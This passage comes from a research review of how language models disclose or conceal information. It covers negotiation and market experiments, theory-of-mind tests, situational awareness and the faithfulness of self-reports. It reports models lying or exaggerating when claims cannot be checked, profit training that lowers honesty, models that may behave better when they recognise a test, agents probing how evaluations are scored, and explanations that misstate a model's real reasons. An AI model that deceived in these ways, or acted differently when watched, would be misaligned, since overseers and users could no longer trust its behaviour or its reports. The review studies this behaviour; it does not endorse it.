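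When c was positive, g was usually near zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had the list. Sellers tended to offer what they thought buyers wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they thought sellers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer's choice prevailed in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the vehicle model or interior sold the car for about the same price as sellers who didn't, with a difference of less than $1,000.

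These measures miss a concession that the other side returns two turns later, and they count every price cut against the seller. But such delayed concessions would have raised the informed side's final score, and neither informed side's score clearly rose. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

In the second experiment, the prompt required negotiators to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before making each offer. The models could do this, but it didn't make agreements between informed negotiators more efficient, and the share of their negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

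The experiment mostly tests how models use information they receive, but it also bears on what they should disclose. The two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 when neither had a list to 1.148 when both did. A negotiator that guarded its priorities as closely as its reservation price would lose some of this benefit. How much it should disclose also depends on the opponent, because these sellers rarely exploited what they knew, but a tougher seller might have.

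### Offers that reveal private information

Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller could make each item for 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was high (80 items) or low (40). The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

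Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side acts optimally given its beliefs and updates those beliefs rationally from the other's moves. In this equilibrium, if the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts it and a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer. The reply therefore reveals the buyer's demand even if the buyer never mentions it.

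The models' negotiations lasted 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible value before deductions for delay. After the deductions specified in the prompts, they achieved 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

The extra rounds may mean that sellers failed to infer demand from the buyer's replies. But the most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and lost very little value except through delay. Liang and Xu think these models were making repeated proposals to get better terms. We can't tell from the outcomes which explanation is right, because they don't show what a seller believed after a counter-offer.

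The weakest models agreed to a contract on which one side lost money in 19.2% of their negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations between mid-tier models and never between the strongest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a similar difference from 15,000 negotiations. Strong models did about equally well at every price level, while weaker ones improved only on high-value items, where a wide gap between the two limits left more room for mistakes. An older or smaller model may therefore fail to profit from information because it bargains poorly in general.

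Liang and Xu also had the models bargain with numerical offers alone. Without conversation, GPT-5-mini's buyers received 51.3% of the gains instead of 41.9%, possibly because they had been revealing their demand when they talked. But the buyers' share fell for Google's two stronger models, so talking didn't consistently hurt the side with private information.

### When candour stops costing anything

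A trader has good reason to keep information private until its last trade, and little reason afterwards. If it announces good news earlier, the other traders will buy and raise the price before it can trade again. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 otherwise. Three AI traders each received part of the information needed to answer a question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. They took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds, and in some markets they could also post public comments.

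Galanis told some traders to maximise their profit in the current round and others to maximise it over all their rounds. The second group had more reason to guard its information, but the instruction had no detectable effect on how well prices reflected the truth or on what the traders shared. In theory, rational traders should arrive at the right price under either instruction, so the result for prices could mean either that the traders were acting strategically without affecting the final price or that they were "just unable to act strategically".

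Galanis compared the traders' public comments with their private notes. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average much shorter than the notes and differed from them in content. This could be secrecy, but people also write more when explaining a decision to themselves than when posting a remark. When traders received a summary of earlier experiments, their comments became shorter relative to their notes and more deceptive, which is clearer evidence that the models could adjust their secrecy.

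The traders were more likely to reveal their information truthfully in rounds 3, 6 and 9, each of which is the last round in one version of the market. Truthfulness rose in rounds 3 and 6 even in nine-round markets, where trading continued, and then fell again. In six-round markets, the first two traders did not become more truthful in their last trades, which came in rounds 4 and 5. Galanis concludes that the models "do not fully grasp the dynamic nature of the market" and cannot plan ahead.

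The pattern could also come from the fixed order of trading. The third trader makes every move in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and may act differently from the others, perhaps because it speaks after hearing from them. Either way, the timing is poor evidence that the models knew when they could be candid without losing anything.

It doesn't fully establish inability either. A trader might know that secrecy would earn it more and share its information anyway because its training favours openness. Consistent openness would fit that explanation better than openness that varies, but if the third trader is only more open than the others, the experiment can't show whether it is unable or unwilling to use secrecy to its advantage.

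### When the other side can check

Honest sellers are more likely to be believed if buyers can check their claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied this in a game about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. A sender sees a profile with 12 or 24 attributes and writes a message that may leave some of them out. A receiver then estimates the whole profile. The receiver can pay to check some attributes, but others can't be checked. The sender pays a small cost for each claim and a heavy penalty if a check exposes a lie.

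The researchers changed the rules for one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing values and left out unfavourable attributes instead.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model changes what it discloses depending on the consequences. A model that always lied or always stayed silent would not have switched between them. However, the prompts described the checks, so Grok didn't have to work out that its lies would fail. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, which gave Grok a separate reason to say more. The result also comes from a single pair of models and may not hold for others.

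Silence can be informative too. Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 5 and can prove them for free. Those with a 5 will do so, and anyone who stays silent must then have at most a 4. This gives applicants with a 4 a reason to prove their score, and so on down the scale until only those with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. In the game, it should be only partial, because claims cost money and an applicant may leave out a good score to avoid paying.

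In the version with 24 attributes, every model left out half or more of the profile on average, weighted by how much each attribute mattered to the sender. Yet as receivers, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing attributes to be almost exactly typical on average. A hiring system that treated missing information this way would reward applicants for hiding their weaknesses.

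Mahmud and colleagues also found that the best senders tended to be poor receivers, and the best receivers poor senders. Of the five models, Kimi was nearly the best sender but the fourth-best receiver, while Gemini was the best receiver but the fourth-best sender. A general understanding of what a message reveals should help in both roles, as it should have helped GPT-5 give better hints in the Chameleon game. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few models, but it fits better with persuading and interpreting attempts to persuade being separate skills than with one shared ability.

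### Training models to make money

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a model may recognise an opportunity to exploit a customer and not take it. This could explain why the car sellers gave buyers what they wanted and got little in return. If so, training a model to seek a better deal should help it use the information it has.

Such training improves results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters earned nearly twice the reward of GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the comparison without such training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and here the reward was for a good price.

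Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B in a similar way, with two methods. The reward was the model's share of the money at stake, with nothing for deception. Trained buyers lowered the average price by about 45% of the amount at stake, and their honesty fell by about 0.35 points on the five-point scale. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method, and their honesty fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. The more aggressive sellers charged more on average than the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.

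These trained sellers probably didn't learn to manage information better, because training helped them about as much when the buyer knew their limit as when the buyer didn't. The first method raised the price by 37% of the amount at stake when the buyer knew the limit and by 35% when the buyer didn't. The second raised it by 48% and 47%, respectively. A seller can't gain by concealing a limit that the buyer already knows, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

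The researchers' examples suggest that training taught the sellers to demand more and hold out longer. In one, two copies of a model trained in both roles bargained over salt. Their messages stayed polite and bland, but the seller asked for $7.00, and the buyer paid $6.50 although it could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17. The trained buyers are a less clear case, because they improved more when the seller didn't know their limit (45%) than when it did (31%). But they had also trained with their limit hidden from the seller, which may explain the difference.

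Profit training shows that models can bargain much harder than they normally do, so their usual results partly reflect priorities or habit. It is weak evidence that untrained models fully understand their information advantage and choose not to use it. Together, the experiments suggest that models have some grasp of the consequences of disclosing information, mainly because they make misleading claims and because Grok changed what it concealed when the checks changed. The evidence that models can use information to their advantage is weaker, since those that knew the other side's limit or priorities usually failed to benefit.

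### Training models to guard information

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect the person they act for. Models without this training often failed to do so. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget and lease constraints.

During training, the model replied to someone with opposing interests, and a second model tried to reconstruct the user's private facts from the reply. A judge then scored how much each fact had leaked. The leakage score was

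L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the second model recovered fact i, and wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how harmful the fact is. The reward was U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the user's task. Suppose a reply completes the task (U = 1) but reveals the user's budget, with a weight of 3, and conceals a less important fact with a weight of 1. Then L is 0.75 and the reward is 0.625. A reply that gets two-thirds of the way and reveals nothing earns slightly more, 0.67, while an evasive reply that achieves nothing earns 0.

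| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

For comparison, the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% without this training. The trained models also made more progress on their tasks, so their results didn't come from refusing to talk. They didn't seem to replace disclosure with lies either. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

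Several findings suggest that the models learned more than a list of forbidden words. When Huang and colleagues replaced the opponent's reconstruction with a direct comparison between the reply and the list of private facts, the trained model leaked 22.6 percentage points more, so learning from what a reader could infer apparently helped. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent not used in their training, Qwen and Llama kept 86.5% and 82.5% of their reduction in leakage. Training Qwen on mathematics or stories instead produced no consistent improvement, so general practice at reasoning wasn't enough.

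On PrincipalBench, an independent test of loyalty, the trained Qwen model's rate of leakage failures fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%, though the low starting rate left less room for improvement. When the trained models did leak, they typically handled a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact nobody had asked for. They may have learned to deflect dangerous questions without recognising that the reasons they volunteer can also reveal information.

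The main difficulty is that withholding private facts was always right in the training examples. The researchers built the scenarios so that the task never required those facts, and they left out cases where the law requires disclosure. A model that never revealed anything from the user's private record would therefore score well. Success against a new opponent doesn't rule out this habit, because the same facts remain harmful to reveal whoever is asking. The researchers acknowledge that cases in which a model must disclose need a separate test.

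A better test would keep the fact the same and change whether disclosing it helps. Suppose a model is negotiating for a tenant who has to move out by 1 March. A landlord with many applicants could exploit this by holding out for a higher rent. Another landlord, whose flat will be empty from that date, might lower the rent for someone certain to move in then. The model would learn about each landlord's situation but get no instruction on whether to mention the date. If it had been trained only on cases where disclosure was harmful and still told the second landlord but not the first, a habit of secrecy couldn't explain the difference. The experimenter could also have the first landlord reveal that they already know the date, in which case the model would gain nothing by dodging the question.

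If the model withheld the date from both landlords, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not understand that the second landlord would respond well, or it might understand this but follow the priority it had learned in training. The experimenter could then tell it to put the tenant's interests first, even if that means revealing private facts. A model that understood the situation should now tell the second landlord the date and still withhold it from the first.

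## Tests of what a model knows about other minds and its own situation

A model negotiating for a tenant must work out what each landlord already knows, and what the landlord would do with the tenant's moving date, to decide sensibly whether to mention it. The outcome of the negotiation is indirect evidence of whether the model has done this. Psychologists have more direct tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or wants, and researchers have adapted many of them for language models. These tests mostly concern the recipient of a disclosure. Other tests concern the model's own situation, which also matters because a model that doesn't recognize it is examining someone has no reason to withhold the marking scheme.

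### The false-belief test

In the standard test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a child learns that a character put an object in one place and left the room, and that someone then moved it. The experimenter asks where the character will look for the object. A child who names the new place has answered from their own knowledge instead of the character's. In another version, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child says what the character thinks is inside.

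Michal Kosinski gave both versions to 11 language models and compared the models with children, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) recount in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so the models couldn't rely on memorised answers. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that theory of mind had either emerged spontaneously in language models or that the classic tests don't really measure it.

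Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already answered an early version of Kosinski's paper by changing small details of the stories. In one, he made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn and had no false belief. GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that such changes mattered, which suggests it had learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually go.

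A model could also fail the altered task because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing, which would be a gap in its knowledge of bags more than of minds. In any case, both men tested whether a model answers correctly when asked what a character believes. But an AI examiner has to take the student's knowledge into account without being asked about it, while it chooses its next question.

### Saying that Mary doesn't know

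Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) separated these two abilities in *SimpleToM*. They collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a person is unaware of something, and avoided words such as "sees" and "thinks" that might give the answer away. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

Each story comes with three questions. The first tests *explicit* theory of mind, or whether the model can identify what the person knows. The other two test *applied* theory of mind, or whether the model can use this to predict or judge what the person does. The table gives the share of correct answers across all stories for three fairly small models tested in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026).

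| Question | Correct answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | 83.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? | Pay | 50.7% | 28.9% | 69.6% |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes | 74.0% | 26.2% | 3.1% |

A model that answered about Mary as Llama usually answered would contradict itself in three steps:

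1. It says that Mary doesn't know about the mould.
2. It predicts that she will report the mould, which she could do only if she knew.
3. When it learns that she paid, it calls this unreasonable, and so blames her for ignoring something that it has just said she didn't know.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Llama scored far lower, at 28.9%, and mostly chose what someone with its own information would do.

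Ambiguity in the stories and questions may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If a story mentions mould, the mould usually matters later, so a model trained to continue text may predict that someone will mention it. GPT-oss mostly predicted that people like Mary would pay but then almost always called the action unreasonable, and it may have treated the last question as being about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. However, Gu and colleagues kept only stories that three human annotators had all approved, and they report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

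Larger models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, eventually including GPT-5. All the recent frontier models were right more than 95% of the time about what people knew, but GPT-5 and several other large models scored at least 30% lower on predicting behaviour. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored above 80% on those predictions.

The third question is the closest to marking an exam. An examiner could agree that a student could not have known that answers needed an example, and still deduct marks for leaving it out. Saxena and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that assess people's conduct in legal or medical settings.

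### Why a model might not use what it knows

Saxena and colleagues measured the explicit-to-applied gap as a model's accuracy on the explicit questions minus its accuracy on the applied ones. On the SimpleToM stories, the gap was 21.0 percentage points for Qwen, 63.6 for GPT-oss and 71.9 for Llama. They considered two explanations for the gap. The models might be unable to infer behaviour from beliefs, or they might have this ability but fail to use it under ordinary questioning.

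A simple intervention helps to tell these apart. The researchers first asked the model whether Mary knew about the mould, then put its answer in the prompt before asking what she would do. Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The reminder contained only what the model had already said about Mary, so much of the original failure came from not using what it could already work out. Gu and colleagues had found a similar improvement in the larger GPT-4o, from 49.5% to 82.8%.

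The reminder helped much less with judgements, raising Llama's accuracy only from 26.2% to 34.0%. Even when reminded of its own statement that Mary didn't know, Llama still condemned people like her about two times in three. Showing Llama a solved example from a similar story raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements to 14.0%. The example was always a question about behaviour, where the right answer is what an unaware person would do. Llama could have learned to pick that kind of answer without taking into account what Mary knew. The researchers also tried adjusting some of each model's parameters on solved examples just before the test, but this raised the overall score only 1.3 to 5.5 points above what the reminder achieved.

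The gap was much smaller on two other sets of tests, and on each of them one model did slightly better on the applied questions. However, no model answered even half of the explicit questions correctly on either set, which makes the smaller gap less encouraging. In one set, DynToM, the characters' beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. Even when the researchers gave the models a correct table of every character's state in every scene, Llama scored only 22.0% overall and GPT-oss 14.5%, compared with about 14% for guessing.

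Saxena and colleagues leave the cause open, but their results suggest that it depends on the task. Unused knowledge explains much of the failure to predict behaviour, but a lack of ability looks more likely where the models failed despite being given the relevant facts. As a simple precaution based on the reminder, an AI examiner's software could ask the model before each message what the student would learn from it, and add the reply to the context. This might improve the examiner's choice of questions more than its marking. The evaluator in Illinois that supplied its own reference terms and then gave full credit for them needed help with both questioning and marking.

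### Tests in which the model decides whether to tell

SimpleToM's questions are about other people's choices. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, had the model itself choose whether to share information. The model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. The model reads an account of players entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. It then learns which player must name the contents of a container. Before that player answers, the model can tell a player something or ask one a question, each with a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty. A correct answer earns the answering player's team one point.

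The value of telling the truth therefore depends on who is listening. If B left before someone replaced the apple in the bag with a ball, telling B about the ball loses the team half a point and earns it a whole one. If B saw the replacement, telling B only loses the half point. If C has to answer and is mistaken, telling C loses half a point and gives the other team a point. This is a nearly ideal test of disclosure because the same statement can help or hurt the team that makes it. It is easier than a real exam in one respect, since the rules specify who is on which side and how many points each action deducts.

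Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, both with and without written reasoning before they answered. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched or exceeded the ten human participants at acting on what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising when their own information might be out of date. In one scenario, the model sees C put an apple in a box, leaves the room while the others stay, and must then name what is in the box. Without reasoning, GPT-5 asked no one, as if nothing could have changed. With reasoning, it worked out that someone might have moved the apple, and asked B. The best models were nearly perfect on every task when they could reason first.

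Ackerman then looked into why the models failed without reasoning. In one control, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. In another, he kept the story but asked directly what a player knew or believed. The table shows averages for the models that had at least partly succeeded, although the last column covers a slightly smaller group.

| What the model had to recognise | Right action, given the story | Right action, given the list | Right answer to a direct question |
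|---|---|---|---|
| That its own information may be out of date | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows the contents | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Whether the player concerned is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | not asked |

For the third row, the direct question was what the teammate wrongly believed. The models almost always answered this correctly, yet they chose the right action only 64.3% of the time. They usually erred by telling too much. Without reasoning, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B that the bag held an orange, although B had been in the room when C put it there. With reasoning, it took this into account and passed. Models without reasoning also tended to give information to opponents who had to answer.

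In an exam, the student has to answer the questions. If a model's habit of supplying missing information carries over, an AI examiner that replies immediately may tell the student whatever they are missing without considering whether it should. Letting the examiner reason first could help, provided the student can't see the reasoning.

Ackerman attributes the failures to the models' weakness at tracking who knows what in a form they can use. The first three rows of the table fit this explanation well. The last row fits less well, because even with the list, the models were wrong in almost a quarter of the cases that depended on whose side a player was on. The list showed what each player knew, but not what an opponent would do with the truth, which falls under the consequence criterion.

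When Ackerman asked the seven weakest models whether the teammate knew the contents, they were right 86.4% of the time, but they acted correctly on this only 44.0% of the time, and the list raised that figure only to 51.7%. One of them was Qwen3-235B, the model used for the car negotiators that inferred the other side's priorities but gained little from doing so. The gap between knowing and doing therefore seems to have at least two causes. Stronger models can use information about other minds once they or someone else has written it out, while weaker ones can't reliably turn it into a decision even then.

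Two results count against the possibility that the successful models were matching the scenarios to familiar text. Adding irrelevant events to the stories made little consistent difference to models without reasoning, but adding changes in what the players knew made them worse, as one would expect if they were tracking knowledge. Ackerman also searched four public collections of training text, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, and found that distinctive phrases from his game were rare or absent. He couldn't search the private data that commercial developers use.

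Some models with reasoning also lied to opponents who already knew the right answer and saved the half point when an opponent was already wrong. This is good evidence that they could foresee the effect of a belief, though they may have copied the tactic from stories about deception. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests this may be because they were trained to have good character. A model that doesn't exploit someone's false belief may therefore still understand it.

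### Coordinating with someone who knows less

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can set aside information its partner doesn't have. The game it used involves Schelling points, which are choices people make because they expect others to make them too. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station.

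The two players each get a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. In an invented example, a baker and a sailor see "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "time".

| Who knows the other's profession | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Salt | It has something to do with both professions |
| Only the baker | Anchor | The sailor knows nothing about the baker, so the baker has to adapt |
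| Neither | Time | It is the only common word that depends on neither profession |

Both players know which of these situations they are in. The researchers ran 90 games for each of 14 models. When only one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best choice nearly every time, but the other models generally succeeded in only 20–30% of games. The better-informed player made most of the errors, choosing "bread" or "salt" as though the partner also knew about the baker. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini struggled unless the researchers prompted it to think about the other player's knowledge.

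The better-informed player is like an AI examiner that can see a marking scheme the student can't. Treating private knowledge as shared would be especially harmful for an examiner, because it would conclude that its hints gave nothing away. The hint-givers in Decrypto made a related mistake about the eavesdropper.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that at least one model from 2026 can avoid the mistake, but the model also generated the game's scenarios, which may have made the best choices more obvious to it. Most of the other models were small or medium-sized, with 1 to 31 billion parameters. The study by Rocca and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the cheap models an operator might use as examiners than about the best ones available.

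### What models know about their own situation

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, what setting it is in and what effects its outputs have there. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) adopt a division of this awareness into self-knowledge, inferences about one's situation, and actions that fit both. An AI examiner with all three would know that it is a language model with instructions the student can't see, infer that an exam is under way, and ask its questions accordingly.

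The division comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure this with a large set of questions. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses several of its tasks. In one, a model has to say whether it could more feasibly persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on its charm and beauty. In another, it picks out the text that it probably wrote. In a third, it reads a piece of text and has to say whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities.

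The third task measures *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Xu and colleagues group it with other questions about a model's current stage, such as training or deployment. They compared 18 models with 36 people on 13 abilities, and this was the only one at which the median model did better than the people. Models have probably read far more test questions than most people, so they may recognise the style. None of the models was newer than the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

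Uuk and colleagues reviewed six assessments of situational awareness and called the evidence "conflicted". Needham and colleagues (2025) reported that models can recognise evaluations, and two other studies also found signs of situational awareness. The reviewers doubted that Needham and colleagues had measured situational awareness, because a model that recognises a public test may just remember it. Phuong and colleagues (2025), whose study the reviewers considered the strongest of the six, found that models failed tasks in which they had to reason about their own situation in a controlled environment. The reviewers also counted Laine and colleagues' results as evidence against situational awareness, partly because scores on their dataset rise with general ability, so it may not measure situational awareness in particular.

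The overall verdict was that situational awareness is "weakly implausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. This verdict is the least stable in the review, since stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". The studies cover models only up to the middle of 2025, and later models may succeed where these failed. A related ability appeared quickly in Ackerman's game, where models without reasoning went from chance to human-level performance at tracking a teammate's knowledge within about two years.

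Evaluation awareness also limits what experiments on disclosure can show, because if a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, it will seem more discreet than it is in real use. Evaluation awareness can't easily explain the leaks in the word games, since the models leaked even though the games are obviously artificial. It gives more reason to distrust low leak rates, particularly when the test is easy to recognise.

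### Being judged and being the judge

An AI examiner needs knowledge of its situation that none of these questions covers. If it had to classify its conversation with the economics student as a test or as ordinary use, "ordinary use" would be correct, because nobody is evaluating the model, even though the student is being tested. To handle the marking scheme well, the examiner has to recognise that it is assessing the student, that its messages can affect the student's mark, and that the student would benefit from seeing the scheme. A model could correctly identify its developer, its training and its stage of deployment without taking any of this into account.

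The two can interfere with each other. An exam contains questions, reference answers and a scoring scheme, much like the benchmarks that developers use to test models. A model that mistook a student's exam for its own test might try to show what it knows, for instance by completing a half-finished answer. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could check it by asking the model, partway through an exam, whose performance the marks will describe. Sometimes a model is assessing someone while being tested itself, like the job interviewers that Ghate and colleagues tested.

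A model acting as an examiner also has to recognise that copies of it may be giving the same exam to a hundred students, and that the early ones can tell the others what it asked. A hint that does little harm in the first conversation can then spoil the other 99. The model can't see this from within a single conversation, so it has to infer it from what it knows about how organisations use such systems.

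In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that AI agents in an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation was scored. If that description is right, the agents treated a judge's criteria as valuable. That doesn't show that a similar model would guard its own criteria when acting as the judge.

There is a reasonable argument that a model that seeks a judge's criteria would also guard its own when it is the judge. Both make sense because people who know the criteria can adapt to them. If the model had learned this as a general fact, it would only have to recognise that it was now the judge. Its training text also contains many examples of both behaviours, such as students trying to guess exam questions and teachers locking them away.

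Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for clues about how it is scored if doing so raises its score, even if no one intended this. But it doesn't teach the model to hide criteria from others unless its developers reward that too. The model may look for clues only about its own score, without any general idea of how valuable criteria are to people.

The available evidence gives this second view some support. In Ackerman's game, models without reasoning that were good at acting on others' knowledge were no better than the rest at recognising the limits of their own, so understanding one position doesn't guarantee understanding the other. The difference was much smaller when the models could reason. GPT-5's results in the Chameleon game are more relevant, because it was much better at exploiting revealing hints than at avoiding them. However, a word game is very different from an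 exam, and GPT-5 was using little reasoning.

### Reversing the roles

None of the studies described so far has tested the same model first as a candidate trying to work out the assessment criteria and then as an examiner trying to keep them hidden. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. For each question q that an examiner might ask, let r(q) be the probability that the model, playing a candidate who hasn't seen the marking scheme, can name the hidden criterion after reading q. The model then plays the examiner in a separate conversation, and a(q) is the probability that it asks q.

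Suppose the model, acting as a student, names the supply criterion 90% of the time after the question about landlords, but only 5% of the time after "Would you like to add anything?" If its grasp of what questions reveal carries over to the role of examiner, it should rarely ask the landlord question in an exam, when its instructions put fair marks first, but ask it more often in a revision session. The comparison should include pairs of questions that are equally good at finding out what the student knows, because otherwise the examiner could have a sound reason for preferring the one that reveals more to the student.

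More capable models may be better both at reading hints and at following instructions to keep secrets, so across models the two abilities would rise together even if they were unrelated. Comparing questions within one model reduces this problem, because general ability is a much weaker explanation if the model avoids exactly those questions that it could exploit as a student.

The experimenter should also ask the model to estimate r(q) while it is the examiner and can see the marking scheme. If it estimates 90% for both questions, it is attributing its own knowledge to the student, as the better-informed players did in Rocca and colleagues' game. If it estimates 90% and 5% but still asks about landlords, it can predict what the question would reveal but doesn't use that prediction when choosing what to ask. The experimenter could then give it time to reason, or stress that fair marks matter,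 to see whether either changes what it asks.

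## What a model's own account of its decisions is worth

The simplest way to find out what a decision-making system was doing is to ask it. A *self-report* is a model's account of its own reasons, knowledge or states. A refused applicant could ask for one about the decision ("What decided my case?") or about a disclosure ("Why did you tell me that?"). A lender's system could answer one correctly and the other wrongly. For instance, it could name the debt ratio that led to the refusal, then give a made-up reason for having mentioned the 40% limit.

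A system's answer to "What decided my case?" is also a disclosure, and a false answer has a different strategic effect from the one its wording suggests. The imaginary lender with 100 applicants earned 34 by lending to everyone with a healthy bank balance on the day they applied. It would have earned 16 more if it had actually based its decisions on cleared debts and disclosed this. Suppose the system says that it looks for cleared debts, but the bank balance still decides. Ten of the 54 creditworthy applicants who would have qualified spend their savings on paying off debts and fall short on the day. The lender now earns 24, so V is −10, and ten people miss out on a loan because they believed the explanation. The result is the same whether the system was mistaken or lying.

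### Plausible reasons and real causes

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often give a plausible reason instead of the real cause. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. No one mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

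In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but the reasoning they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the real cause because they had introduced it. No one does this in an ordinary loan decision, so an investigator has to infer the cause from many decisions.

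### Recovering the decisive factor from choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models from four families to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one version, the models chose between drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with the goal of getting the best outcome for patients over five years. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to name its choice and the attribute that mattered most in that choice.

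The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices. It estimates the probability p of choosing option A from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f,

where d_f is A's lead on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the weight that best fits the choices. The attribute whose product β_f × d_f does most to favour the predicted option counts as the decisive one.

Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A leads by two levels on efficacy, and drug B leads by one level on each of the other two. The sum is 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the model should choose A about 67% of the time, and efficacy is decisive. If A instead led by one level on efficacy and two on safety, safety would be decisive despite its lower weight. A model's account of its general priorities could therefore be correct even when its explanation of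 a particular choice is wrong.

The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, and the attribute that the model named matched the regression's decisive attribute 61.0% of the time. The other 39% can't all be counted as misreports, because when the regression predicts the wrong option, its decisive attribute favours the option that the model rejected, and a sensible explanation would name a different one. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

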